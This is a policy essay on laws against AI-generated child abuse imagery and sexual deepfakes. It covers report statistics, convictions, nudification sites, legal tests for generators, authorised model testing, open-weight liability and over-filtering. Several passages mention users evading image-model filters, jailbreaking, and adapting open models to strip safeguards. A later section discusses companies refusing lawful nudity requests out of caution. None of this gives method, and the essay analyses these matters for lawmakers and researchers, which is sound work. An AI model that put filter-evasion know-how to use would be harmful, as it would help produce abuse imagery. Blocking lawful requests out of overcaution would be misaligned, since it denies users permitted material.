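Anyone who wants to ban an image for what it depicts has to explain why the law tolerates so many depictions of murder. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, posed this as a puzzle about video games. Most people see nothing wrong with killing computer-controlled characters, because nobody really dies. No real child suffers in a game that simulates child abuse either, yet almost everyone thinks playing it would be wrong. Unless there is a relevant difference between the two, a consistent player must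 either accept both or give up both.

Appealing to indirect effects does not resolve the puzzle on its own. If simulated abuse might corrupt the player, so might simulated murder, and *Grand Theft Auto* would need the same defence. *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015) allows that evidence could one day show a difference in their effects, but argues that there is no reason to assume one in advance.

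The paper rejects the intuition that virtual murder is always acceptable and virtual child abuse never is. It argues that the morality of a virtual act depends on how the game invites the player to engage with it. In *Uncharted*, an adventure series, the hero mostly kills in self-defence. Someone who skipped the story and played only to enact a fantasy of murdering people would be doing something worse with the same software. By the same reasoning, a serious story might depict child abuse without wrongdoing. *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020) instead emphasises whether a simulation feels real to the person inside it.

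Montefiore and Formosa, by contrast, argue that the intuitions behind a narrower version of the puzzle may have no moral foundation. Survey research confirms that people commonly judge fictional murder more acceptable than fictional sexual assault, in games and in other media, but it does not show that this judgment is justified.

The most promising difference for lawmakers is purpose. Few people play a shooting game to satisfy a desire to kill, whereas pornography exists to arouse the viewer. The English offence for non-photographic images already takes purpose into account, since it applies only to pornographic images. But the dilemma is about morality, and many immoral acts are legal. Purpose can explain why enjoying a virtual image of abuse reflects badly on the viewer. Justifying punishment requires a further premise, either that the law may punish bad character or that the viewer's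 enjoyment endangers someone.

### What evidence would change minds

Researchers cannot run a randomized experiment, because it would mean giving people the images and counting the children they then abused. They could improve on existing studies by recruiting people who are attracted to children but have no convictions, promising them confidentiality, and asking them over several years what they had viewed and done. This would show whether the viewing or the abuse came first, and could also separate people who view only virtual images from everyone else.

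Changes in the law are another way to test whether virtual images cause harm. Since *Anderegg*, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin have had a different federal rule from the rest of the US on keeping obscene virtual images at home. State laws and charges for receipt or production reduce the practical difference, so it is probably too small to show up in abuse statistics. A country that legalised or banned virtual images and changed nothing else would be a much better test than the Czech Republic in 1989.

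Someone who accepts the US Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning would need evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse to support a ban. A study would come close if it showed that access to wholly virtual images made people more likely to abuse a child, after accounting for their existing interests, and by more than laws against the abuse itself could offset. Proof that demand for AI images was leading offenders to abuse children for training material would be even more direct. An effect confined to a few high-risk people would probably not justify a general ban, though it could justify conditions on those people after a conviction.

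Supporters of the UK and Australian bans should reconsider if good evidence showed that legal access to virtual images reduced abuse, because laws passed to protect children would then be exposing some of them to abuse. The finding would not persuade a legal moralist, who objects to the images whatever their effects. Nor would proof of a modest risk persuade someone who thinks the state should not regulate what people look at in private.

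## Which rules can be enforced?

Even a well-justified ban protects nobody if breaches stay hidden or the authorities can't reach the offender. The rules differ in how an offence is discovered, what the authorities have to prove, whom they can reach, and what a conviction or fine prevents. Statistics on AI-generated abuse images are an unreliable guide to how offences are discovered because they mix several different things.

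### What a "report" counts

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 1.5 million of them had some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of these after scanning the data it uses to train its models, and its reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. The National Association of Attorneys General probably reached its figure of 400,000 by leaving out Amazon's reports.

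Companies report to NCMEC through a form with a single box for "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn complains that companies tick it for new AI images, written requests, attempts to upload known abuse images, and old images found in training data. Amazon has said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78 per cent of the AI-linked reports from the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-generated images, though the press had described them as a flood of such images. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, and a high percentage of these were false.

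NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page separates the 2025 reports by type:

| What the report concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' reports of CSAM in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a written request | Over 30,000 |
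| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a written request | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | Over 133,000 |

NCMEC's figure of 182,000 reports about offenders is the sum of the three rows on users. Most of those reports began when someone gave an existing abuse file to an AI service. That person had probably broken older laws before the model produced anything. The reports are therefore better evidence that AI companies can catch people who hold real abuse images than that police can find people who generate new ones.

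The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) instead counts reports, each of which is a webpage or URL that may contain one illegal image or many. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the IWF acted on 199 AI-related reports from January to October 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025. But the number of AI-generated images and videos it found fell from 6,459 to 5,560 between the two periods.

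The IWF counted 491 reports in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 total is lower than the earlier figure for the first ten months of that year, so the IWF probably revised its count. More recent figures cover only images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 6,310 for the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 for all of 2025.

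AI-generated material is still a small part of the IWF's work. It made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 491 webpages made up about one in 640 of the 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). These figures count only what analysts found online, so they are almost no guide to images that people generate at home and keep.

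### How private use comes to light

Someone who asks a hosted service for an illegal image leaves a record that the company can report. OpenAI sent roughly 80 times more reports to NCMEC in one period of 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. No company receives a record of what someone generates with an open-weight model on a home computer.

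New images are also harder to detect when they do reach a company's servers. Platforms mostly use *hash-matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known abuse images. Some versions can recognise resized or filtered copies, but a newly generated picture has no match until an analyst has catalogued it. Companies may also not say that a picture is AI-generated. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000.

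The two main US cases on wholly virtual images show how investigators discover private generation. They found Steven Anderegg only because Meta reported his messages to a minor. In *United States v. Yener* (2026), the defendant was already facing separate terrorism-related charges. Investigators found the images outside his home, in a storage unit and on his person at a diner. The court accepted the trial judge's reasoning in *Anderegg* about the home, but refused to treat a phone carried outside it as equivalent to a home.

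Nobody in either case detected the act of generation. A possession offence therefore works mostly as an extra charge once police have searched a device for some other reason, or once the owner has shared something. It still lets officers seize the files and charge a suspect when they cannot prove he sent them to anyone. But police are least likely to find people who generate images and never share them, and those people can be punished only under an output rule or a creation offence.

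Victims are another source of reports. Under-18s in the UK can use Report Remove when a sexual image of them is online or might be. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports involved illegal material. The service began asking whether an image was fake only in 2025, which may account for some of the increase. Children and adults can report only the images they know about, so victims are unlikely to report a fake that its maker never shares.

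### Telling real children from generated ones

IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their glossy, airbrushed look. This stopped working in 2025 because many generated pictures had become as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that analysts often know a picture is synthetic only because they are familiar with the victim. They don't have this clue when the child is unknown to them.

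This is a bigger problem in US courts than in English ones, because US prosecutors may have to prove that the child is real. Some offenders falsely claim that AI made their recordings of real abuse. The IWF calls this the "deepfake defence", but cites no acquittal based on it. The US government could not name one in 2002 either, although the claim is far more believable now.

An output rule does not help with the investigation before the trial. Police who find a realistic image still need to know whether a child is in danger, whatever the charge will be. They also cannot stop once they establish that AI was involved, because the person who made the image may also be abusing the child in it. NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

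### Convictions so far

The longest sentences have gone to people who also harmed real children or traded in images of them. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used software with AI functions to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, often for paying customers, and had also encouraged others to rape children. Police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom. In 2023 a US federal court sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in North Carolina, to 40 years. He had used AI to alter pictures of real minors and had also secretly recorded children. Neither case establishes what sentence a court would impose for wholly virtual images alone.

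Australian sentences for less serious cases have been much shorter. In 2024 a Tasmanian man received two years for offences involving child abuse material, much of it AI-generated, and a Melbourne man received 13 months for offences that included using an AI program to produce such material.

Conduct rules have also led to penalties over images of adults. An English court sentenced Brandon Tyler to five years in April 2025 for offences that included using an online forum to post fake sexual images of women he knew. Later that year, Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women, in a civil case brought by the eSafety Commissioner. Both men had made their images public, so victims and investigators could find them. England's newer offences of creating and requesting fakes carry a maximum of six months, so they could not have produced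 Tyler's sentence.

These cases show that courts can apply output and conduct rules to AI images. They do not show that the rules deter anyone, and a handful of reported convictions is not enough to tell how many offenders escape. Enforcement also requires tracing each offender. NCMEC reports that 77 per cent of its 2025 reports involved users outside the US and only 9 per cent users inside it. It works with police in 170 countries and territories, but more than a tenth of company reports lacked enough information to locate the offence. For some companies, including xAI and the image-generation firm Invoke AI, the share was over half. NCMEC says that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

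### What happened to the tools

Nudification sites need customers, so they have to be visible. This makes them much easier to find than a private user, but it has not made them easy to shut down. Nine of the ten sites in Mantzarlis's audit were still online on the first morning of the EU ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research, according to NewsIreland.EU. Their support for the ban hardly affects the finding that the sites were still online, since anyone can check whether a website loads.

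A check on the first morning showed that most of the leading sites had stayed despite the threat of a €35 million fine, known months in advance. It was too early to measure the effect of investigations, which had barely begun. Some of the authorities were also unprepared. According to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland's AI Office, which has a large role because companies such as Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, was five months old. Germany was further along. Köver reports that its Federal Network Agency took over supervision in the summer and received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act.

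Earlier legal action had mixed results. In 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites. Henry's *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?* reports that people visited these sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a small sum compared with the $2.6 million to $18.4 million that 18 sites made in six months, according to a 2025 study cited by Henry.

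The 16 sites in the San Francisco case averaged about 33 million visits a month, slightly fewer than the ten sites in the December 2026 check. The two lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that two years of lawsuits reduced demand for the leading sites.

In 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the app CrushAI after the company had run more than 87,000 rule-breaking advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta also blocks searches for words like "nudify", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. But in December 2026 Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites. Suing one advertiser does little to stop the next, and Meta is better placed than any court to check advertisements before they run.

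The eSafety Commissioner had a clearer success. In September 2025 it formally warned a UK-based company whose nudification services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and by the end of November the company had blocked Australian users. The regulator did not need to find those users or prove what they had made. But the services stayed open elsewhere, and Henry points out that Australians can get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The Australian Government accepted that its plan to restrict such tools "won't eliminate the problem of abusive technology in one fell swoop".

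In the UK, there was no public sign of a prosecution under section 99 by early December 2026. The offence was five months old and police had received guidance on it only in October, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence of whether it will work. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the nudification company Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check that its users were adults, not for the images produced.

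Operators can also be hard to trace when a victim sues. A 16-year-old in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff in federal court in late 2025, alleging that classmates had used the tool on photographs from her Instagram account. She says in her complaint that there is "no way to determine how far the images of her were distributed", according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Italy's data protection authority took a quicker route in October 2025 by banning ClothOff from processing Italian users' data, as MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports. The authority did not have to prove that any particular image was unlawful, but its order protects only people in Italy, and a foreign company may ignore it.

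### Pressure on the companies in between

Most nudification sites depend on larger firms that authorities can reach. A site needs a host, a domain name and a way to take payments, and it usually needs a search engine to bring in customers. Shultz and colleagues argue that EU law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. Placing duties on the firms that supply these sites would let a regulator in Berlin or Dublin act against a site without finding its owner.

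Research on websites that host sexual deepfakes suggests that this could work, because the sites share suppliers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and identified 88 sites hosting non-consensual AI-generated images, 38 of them dedicated to such images. Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail dominated the services behind the sites. Google responded that it could not investigate without the specific domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). California's 30-day rule is designed to address that objection, since the deadline starts when a supplier receives evidence about a particular service.

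Some suppliers matter more than others. A site can replace an email account in minutes, but it may have to close if it loses its data or its card payments. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and blamed the permanent loss of a critical service provider. The closure shut out every user, whereas the penalty against Rotondo, who had posted his images there, punished only him.

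App stores appear to have had some success in keeping out nudification apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store that were specifically for making nudes. But a Google search immediately brought up websites that reviewed and promoted nudification sites. Google had pledged in 2024 to remove such links or bury them in its results, according to the Fuller Project, which also reports that a Danish organisation, Digitalt Ansvar, found Google was falling behind on the pledge. Search results can also outlast the sites. Shultz and colleagues found that records from removed domains, including some that authorities had seized, were still indexed under the names of 26 members of the European Parliament. They want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

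None of this pressure stops someone from using a model already on their computer, and it may also not reach the sites where people obtain models. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited Spaces, small applications that users run on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's rules forbid non-consensual sexual images, but only 3 per cent of the Spaces examined moderated their output. Removing one application leaves the underlying model available to other developers. Hugging Face could also remove models built for abuse, which would make them harder for newcomers to find.

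### How the rules compare

The ranks below run from 1, the easiest to enforce, to 4. They are judgments rather than measurements, and the ranks for capability rules and provider duties rest on much newer evidence than the others. Provider duties rank high for ease of enforcement only when they apply to established companies that run their own models, not to small sites with anonymous owners or publishers of open-weight models.

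| Question | Output rule | Conduct rule | Capability rule | Provider duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does an offence come to light? | **3.** Companies report images on their servers, but private files surface through sharing or a device search (*Anderegg*, *Yener*) | **4.** Often the victim has to find the image first (Report Remove) | **1.** Sellers need to be visible to customers, though private copies stay hidden (Mantzarlis) | **2.** Outsiders can test a service but cannot see all its safeguards (Mantzarlis) |
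| What must the authorities prove? | **1.** In the UK, mainly the image and the suspect's knowledge of it; more in the US | **2.** Who acted, and that consent was missing; courts have done this (Tyler, Rotondo) | **3.** What the tool is for; no known test of section 99 in court | **4.** That safeguards were inadequate, when the company holds most of the evidence |
| Who can they reach? | **2.** Whoever has the device, once police find it | **3.** People who post images, if police can trace them; many are abroad (NCMEC) | **4.** Often sellers abroad; nine of ten sites stayed online (Mantzarlis) | **1.** Large companies with staff and money at stake (xAI) |
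| What does a penalty prevent? | **Joint 3.** One person's further offences, and access to the seized files (Nelson) | **Joint 3.** One person's further acts, but other people's copies remain (Rotondo) | **2.** Supply of one tool, until customers find another (San Francisco, eSafety) | **1.** The same output for every user of the service, if the fix works (Grok) |

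## What does each rule catch by mistake?

Authorities can enforce a clear rule against the wrong people, and even a carefully written rule can miss the most harmful product. Courts have barely begun to apply capability rules and provider duties, so most claims about the errors these will produce are still predictions. A set of hypothetical products makes those predictions easier to check.

### Four products and four tests

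The four products are:

- a nudification site that sells fake nudes made from uploaded photographs and only asks customers to tick a box about consent;
- an open-weight model that a hobbyist has trained further to produce forbidden images and posted online for others to download;
- a general-purpose image model, offered through a company's chatbot, with filters so weak that ordinary requests get past them;
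- the same model with strong filters, which one determined user manages to evade.

The "sole or dominant purpose" test comes from Kate Chaney's 2025 bill in the Australian Parliament. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses "made or adapted for use". Section 99 uses a reasonable person's judgment and allows an "all reasonable steps" defence. The EU ban depends on a system's intended purpose and, where the forbidden material is a foreseeable result, on its safety measures.

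The table assumes that every test covers both CSAM and fake intimate images of adults, so that it compares only the wording. The Australian test and section 72 actually cover only CSAM, and section 99 covers only images of adults. The table also leaves out the separate offences a user may commit by creating or keeping an image.

| | "Sole or dominant purpose" | "Made or adapted for use" | Reasonable person, "all reasonable steps" | EU safety measures |
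|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nudification site** | Operator and visitors, unless lawful functions outweigh the nudes | Operator | Operator, because a tick-box is not enough | Operator |
| **Adapted open-weight model** | Hobbyist for supplying it, and anyone who downloads it | Hobbyist, and anyone who keeps a copy | Hobbyist, but not people who only keep a copy | Hobbyist, if posting it counts as putting a system on the market; original developer only if little modification was needed |
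| **General-purpose model, weak filters** | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody, unless the company promotes that use | Company |
| **Same model, strong filters evaded** | Nobody | Nobody, except perhaps someone who distributes a tool for evading them | Same | Not the company, if it corrects misuse it learns about; possibly the user, if acting professionally |
| **Harmful product it misses** | A site that bundles nudes with lawful functions; the weakly filtered model | The weakly filtered model | The weakly filtered model | A model that someone adapts and uses only at home |
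| **Lawful product it may catch** | Hardly any | A model adapted to test safeguards | An app for consenting adults or patients | A useful product whose developer misjudged which filters were enough |

The limits on subject matter complicate even the case of the nudification site. If most of its customers want nudes of adults, the operator could argue that producing child abuse material is neither the site's dominant purpose nor the use it was made for, even if the site works just as well on a photograph of a 15-year-old. Section 99 still applies because of the adult images, and the EU ban covers CSAM as a foreseeable result.

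The three tests that depend on purpose all tend to miss general-purpose models with weak filters, which is roughly the Grok case. The UK government chose to limit its offence in this way. In July 2025 a minister said it would criminalise models that developers had "optimised to create child sexual abuse material", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 99 may still give prosecutors a way to act, because the reasonable person has to consider "all the circumstances". A company that keeps supplying an unfiltered editing feature after newspapers have shown what people do with it is in a weaker position than it was at launch.

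None of the four tests makes the company liable just because a user evaded strong filters. That seems right, since only removing the image generator would guarantee that nobody evades its filters. But section 72 could apply to someone who distributes the method. Because the offence covers things that facilitate the creation of CSAM, a file written to help people defeat a filter might count as a generator. A security researcher who published a similar file as a warning would have to prove that the purpose was to prevent crime.

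Section 99 is also the most likely to catch a lawful product. An example would be software that shows a patient a realistic picture of her own chest after reconstructive surgery. A reasonable person could well consider it a generator of purported intimate images. The patient's consent would not exempt the software, so its maker would have to rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence. A hospital supplier could probably prove that defence by giving only clinics access, but a small developer selling to the public would find it harder.

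Australia has since considered a test that also takes users' behaviour into account. According to *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, the draft law of that name would let the eSafety Commissioner act against services "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes. The words "or used" prevent an operator from defending itself by showing that it designed the service for a legitimate purpose, if customers mostly use it to make fake nudes. They also mean that an innocent photo editor could become a target if enough abusers moved to it. That risk is easier to accept here than in a criminal statute, because the regulator would cut off access to a product, not send its maker to prison.

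### Output rules: fiction and adult actors

Output rules have led to convictions over cartoons, as in *McEwen v Simmons*. UK courts, unlike US ones, cannot strike down a law for overbreadth, so people there depend on careful drafting and prosecutors' restraint.

Parliament has continued to extend output rules with section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not in force in late August. It creates an offence of possessing or publishing certain realistic pornographic images in which a participant is under 16 or "is pretending to be", so it can cover a performance by consenting adults. Possession carries up to three years in prison and publication up to five. The people in the image only have to look real to a reasonable person, so the offence can also cover AI-generated adults pretending to be under 16. In *Free Speech Coalition* the US Supreme Court struck down a ban partly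 because it covered films with young-looking adult actors.

Defenders of section 107 can point to several limits. It does not apply if it would be "fanciful" to think the performer was really under 16, so an obviously middle-aged actor in a school uniform should not make an image illegal. Classified films are generally exempt. Adults who took part have a defence if nobody suffered non-consensual harm, but they may share the image only with the other participants. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to a prosecution.

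These limits should keep most mainstream fiction out of court. They give less protection to an amateur who draws or generates pictures privately, has no classification certificate and may not be able to explain the work's purpose to a jury. The usual reply is that the older offence for drawings applies only to images that are both pornographic and obscene, so a serious work about abuse should fail at least one of those tests. That is a good reply for a published graphic novel, but it may not help someone whose computer the police have already seized until after months of investigation.

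### When testing a model is a crime

A ban on making child sexual abuse material applies to both an abuser and an engineer checking whether a filter works. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that AI developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether models could produce such material, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead. For example, a company could test whether its model refused related but lawful requests, and infer from the results how it would respond to unlawful ones.

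This overreach is unusual because the rule obstructs its own aim. It also conflicts with providers' duties, since the EU expects a company to have safeguards that reliably prevent CSAM, but the company could commit a crime by testing them directly in Britain.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses the problem by letting a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The testing must aim to find out whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it that way. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine, charge fees, and allow a minister to suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

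The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing extreme pornography. It can also cover possessing a CSAM generator, which the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives as an example. It extends to possessing a "paedophile manual" too, perhaps because a tester's notes on how a filter failed could count as guidance.

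The section 99 offence is missing from the list of offences the defence covers. If an authorised laboratory adapts an open-weight model to see how easily it can produce fake nudes of adults, the defence could protect the laboratory when it creates an image, but not when it adapts the model. For the adaptation, the laboratory would have to rely on section 99's own defences, such as acting to prevent crime. Ministers can easily close this gap by adding the offence to the list through regulations.

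The power to set up the scheme has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until a minister makes the regulations and authorises a tester. When the UK government announced the plan in November 2025, it named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also promised an expert group to help prevent leaks of illegal images and protect the researchers' wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

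Authorising only a few testers is safer in some ways. Offenders could try to use a general research exception as an excuse, and images could leak from each additional tester. But university researchers and small developers who are not authorised face the same legal risk as before, while larger competitors can test their products properly.

The scheme is also voluntary, because section 111 permits testing but does not require it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question to ministers in January about making tests compulsory, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reports that some campaigners thought the government needed to do more. A company that prefers not to know how its model behaves can decline to apply. Provider duties, unlike the testing scheme, can penalise that choice.

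### Conduct rules: when the offender is a classmate

Many of the people police identify as suspects in sexual deepfake cases are children, although legislators usually justify these offences by describing adult abusers and commercial sites. South Korea's National Police Agency identified 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024. About four in five (548) were teenagers, and 104 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there.

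Spanish and US authorities have brought cases against groups of pupils. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for making and spreading fake nudes of girls in the town of Almendralejo, and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. That December, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys over hundreds of fake images of girls they knew. Each boy faced 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, among other charges.

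The Korean figures do not show how common such behaviour is among teenagers, and they may reflect who gets caught as much as who offends. Pupils tend to share pictures within a school, where victims soon hear about them and can often name the person responsible. An adult who makes fakes alone at home is much harder to find.

These cases are not mistakes in the same sense as a prosecution over a cartoon, because the girls were real, they had not consented, and the maker's age does not reduce the humiliation of having classmates see the picture. But laws written for adult abusers can impose labels and penalties that do not fit a 14-year-old, who may not understand that they have used a free app to commit a serious crime.

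English law makes the mismatch worse because its offence of creating a fake without consent covers only images of adults. If a pupil makes a realistic fake of an 18-year-old classmate, the offence is creating a purported intimate image, which carries a maximum of six months in prison for an adult offender. If the classmate is 17, the pupil may have made an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, for which the adult maximum is ten years. So the heaviest charges against pupils in England come from an output rule, even though the pupils' wrong was acting without a classmate's consent.

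Police, prosecutors and judges can soften the result when a rule catches a child. In England, children are criminally responsible from age ten, but police can record a child's offence and take no further action if that is in the public interest. Youth courts also sentence differently from adult courts. In Spain, the Badajoz court chose probation and education. In Australia, prosecutors need the Attorney-General's consent to bring federal child abuse material charges against anyone under 18.

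Discretion may still lead to different outcomes for similar children, depending on the school, the police force and the amount of press attention. A separate youth offence, with a maximum penalty that reflects the offender's age and a presumption in favour of education, would be more predictable. Prosecutors would still need the serious charges for the rare teenager who blackmails victims or sells images.

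A provider duty can treat young users differently without a court case. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), Ofcom's rules of November 2026 would require platforms to permanently ban people who share CSAM, but only if they are adults. There may also be an exception for people who promptly report an unwanted image, since someone could otherwise get a rival banned by sending them one. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

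### Developers who give their models away

Developers who publish a model's weights give up control of it, so a rule that made them responsible for every later use would effectively ban publishing image models. AlgorithmWatch accepted the need for an EU ban on non-consensual deepfakes but tried to keep it from having this effect. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) proposed that providers should be liable only if they failed to install adequate safeguards. They also proposed that a third party who removed the safeguards should be liable, and that the ban should then apply to the new system, not the original model.

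The final EU text largely follows this approach, because the route based on missing safeguards applies only if the system can produce the material without "significant technical modification". The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) is still worried. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which AlgorithmWatch also signed, says the distinction matters for open-source developers but that nobody should be liable "simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken, adapted or misused".

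Everyone in this dispute can agree that a developer should not be liable if a skilled team spent months retraining its model, but should be liable if anyone can turn off the only safeguard by changing a setting. Many real cases lie between these extremes. Offenders share ready-made adaptations, so a modification that took an expert weeks to develop may take the next person a few minutes to install. If "significant" refers to the expert's work, almost every developer escapes liability. If it refers to the installer's effort, a developer could become liable because of something a stranger published after the model's release.

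Testing before release does not solve this problem. AISI expects offenders to keep misusing open-weight models on their own computers, and says checks on base models "cannot fully prevent misuse". Its safety protocol, published with the child protection organisation Thorn, also advises sites that host models. Those sites can remove an adaptation built for abuse while leaving the original model online, which burdens lawful users much less than holding the original developer liable.

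Developers can also reduce the risk by keeping sexual images out of the training data, but that affects lawful uses too. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users complained that it often produced mangled human bodies, and many blamed the removal of nude images from its training data. A model that draws anatomy poorly is less useful to medical illustrators and figure painters as well as to abusers.

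### Blocking lawful pictures to be safe

Under the EU ban, a company risks a large fine if it lets through too many forbidden images, but faces no matching fine if it refuses a lawful request. A cautious company will therefore tend to refuse borderline requests, and perhaps all requests for nudity.

Suppose a service receives a million requests involving nudity and 10,000 of them are abusive. Its filter blocks 99 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks only 5 per cent of the others. It stops 9,900 abusive requests but also refuses 49,500 lawful ones, or five for every abusive one. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever lawful requests greatly outnumber abusive ones. A less sensitive filter would block fewer lawful requests but miss more abuse.

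EDRi expects the EU ban to encourage this over-filtering. It lists sex workers, consensual adult expression, sexual and reproductive health information, and security testing among the things at risk. It also objects that the ban emphasises body parts and whether a person is identifiable, when the real issue for adults is consent. That criticism is only partly fair, because the final text requires explicit consent. But a filter can detect a body part in a picture much more easily than it can determine whether the person agreed, so a company may block by body part even though legality depends on consent.

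Requiring companies to verify consent could overreach in a different way. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps to get consent from every real person shown in the content they create, except for art and satire. Taken literally, that would require an app to contact everyone in a group photograph before brightening it. The EU ban is more practical because it requires consent only for intimate or sexually explicit material.

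In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in early 2026, Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful wording "to avoid any unintended consequences". Slovenia supported the aim but did not want the ban to duplicate existing EU law. Finland opposed anything that would complicate or delay the wider package, including new prohibitions, arguing that companies needed predictability and time to prepare. That concern proved reasonable, since the guidelines the Commission published on the day the ban began to apply were only a draft.

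Australia's duty of care met similar objections. Mallesons, commenting on the September 2026 draft, predicted that the threat of large fines would lead companies to remove material that does not cause the harms the law targets. The firm also pointed out that companies cannot give children more protection than adults without identifying which users are children, which may mean checking everyone's age. The draft exempted lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but a company might have to inspect a conversation to know whether it qualified. Mallesons also objected that ministers could add categories of harmful material by regulation, with less scrutiny than an Act of Parliament receives.

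Britain has also had to trade off detection against privacy. Ofcom's new rules require large platforms to look for previously unknown CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. Martin reports that for encrypted chats, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that police have identified. Ofcom acknowledges that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". An innocent member could lose access to a group because of a picture somebody else chose.

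Supporters of provider duties can reply that a mistaken refusal usually does much less damage than a mistaken prosecution. A painter refused by one AI service can try another or paint by hand. Someone wrongly charged with possessing CSAM may lose their job and family. This argument is weaker if every large service adopts the same cautious filter, or if the refused request was for health information that a teenager was too embarrassed to seek elsewhere.

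There is little evidence yet on how much lawful material the new duties will suppress. EDRi and Mallesons made predictions about laws that had not taken effect, and neither gave an estimate. Australia's draft would at least have helped produce some data, because it required companies to have a complaints process and let the regulator make them publish statistics on their moderation decisions. Those statistics would be more useful if they included how often a company reversed a refusal after a complaint.

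## Do the lessons hold for other AI law?

Legislators use the same four kinds of rule against other AI risks, from fake campaign videos to models that might help someone build a weapon. A rule that works for sexual images may fail there, because it often relies on a feature of the images that other outputs lack. Five questions bring these features out:

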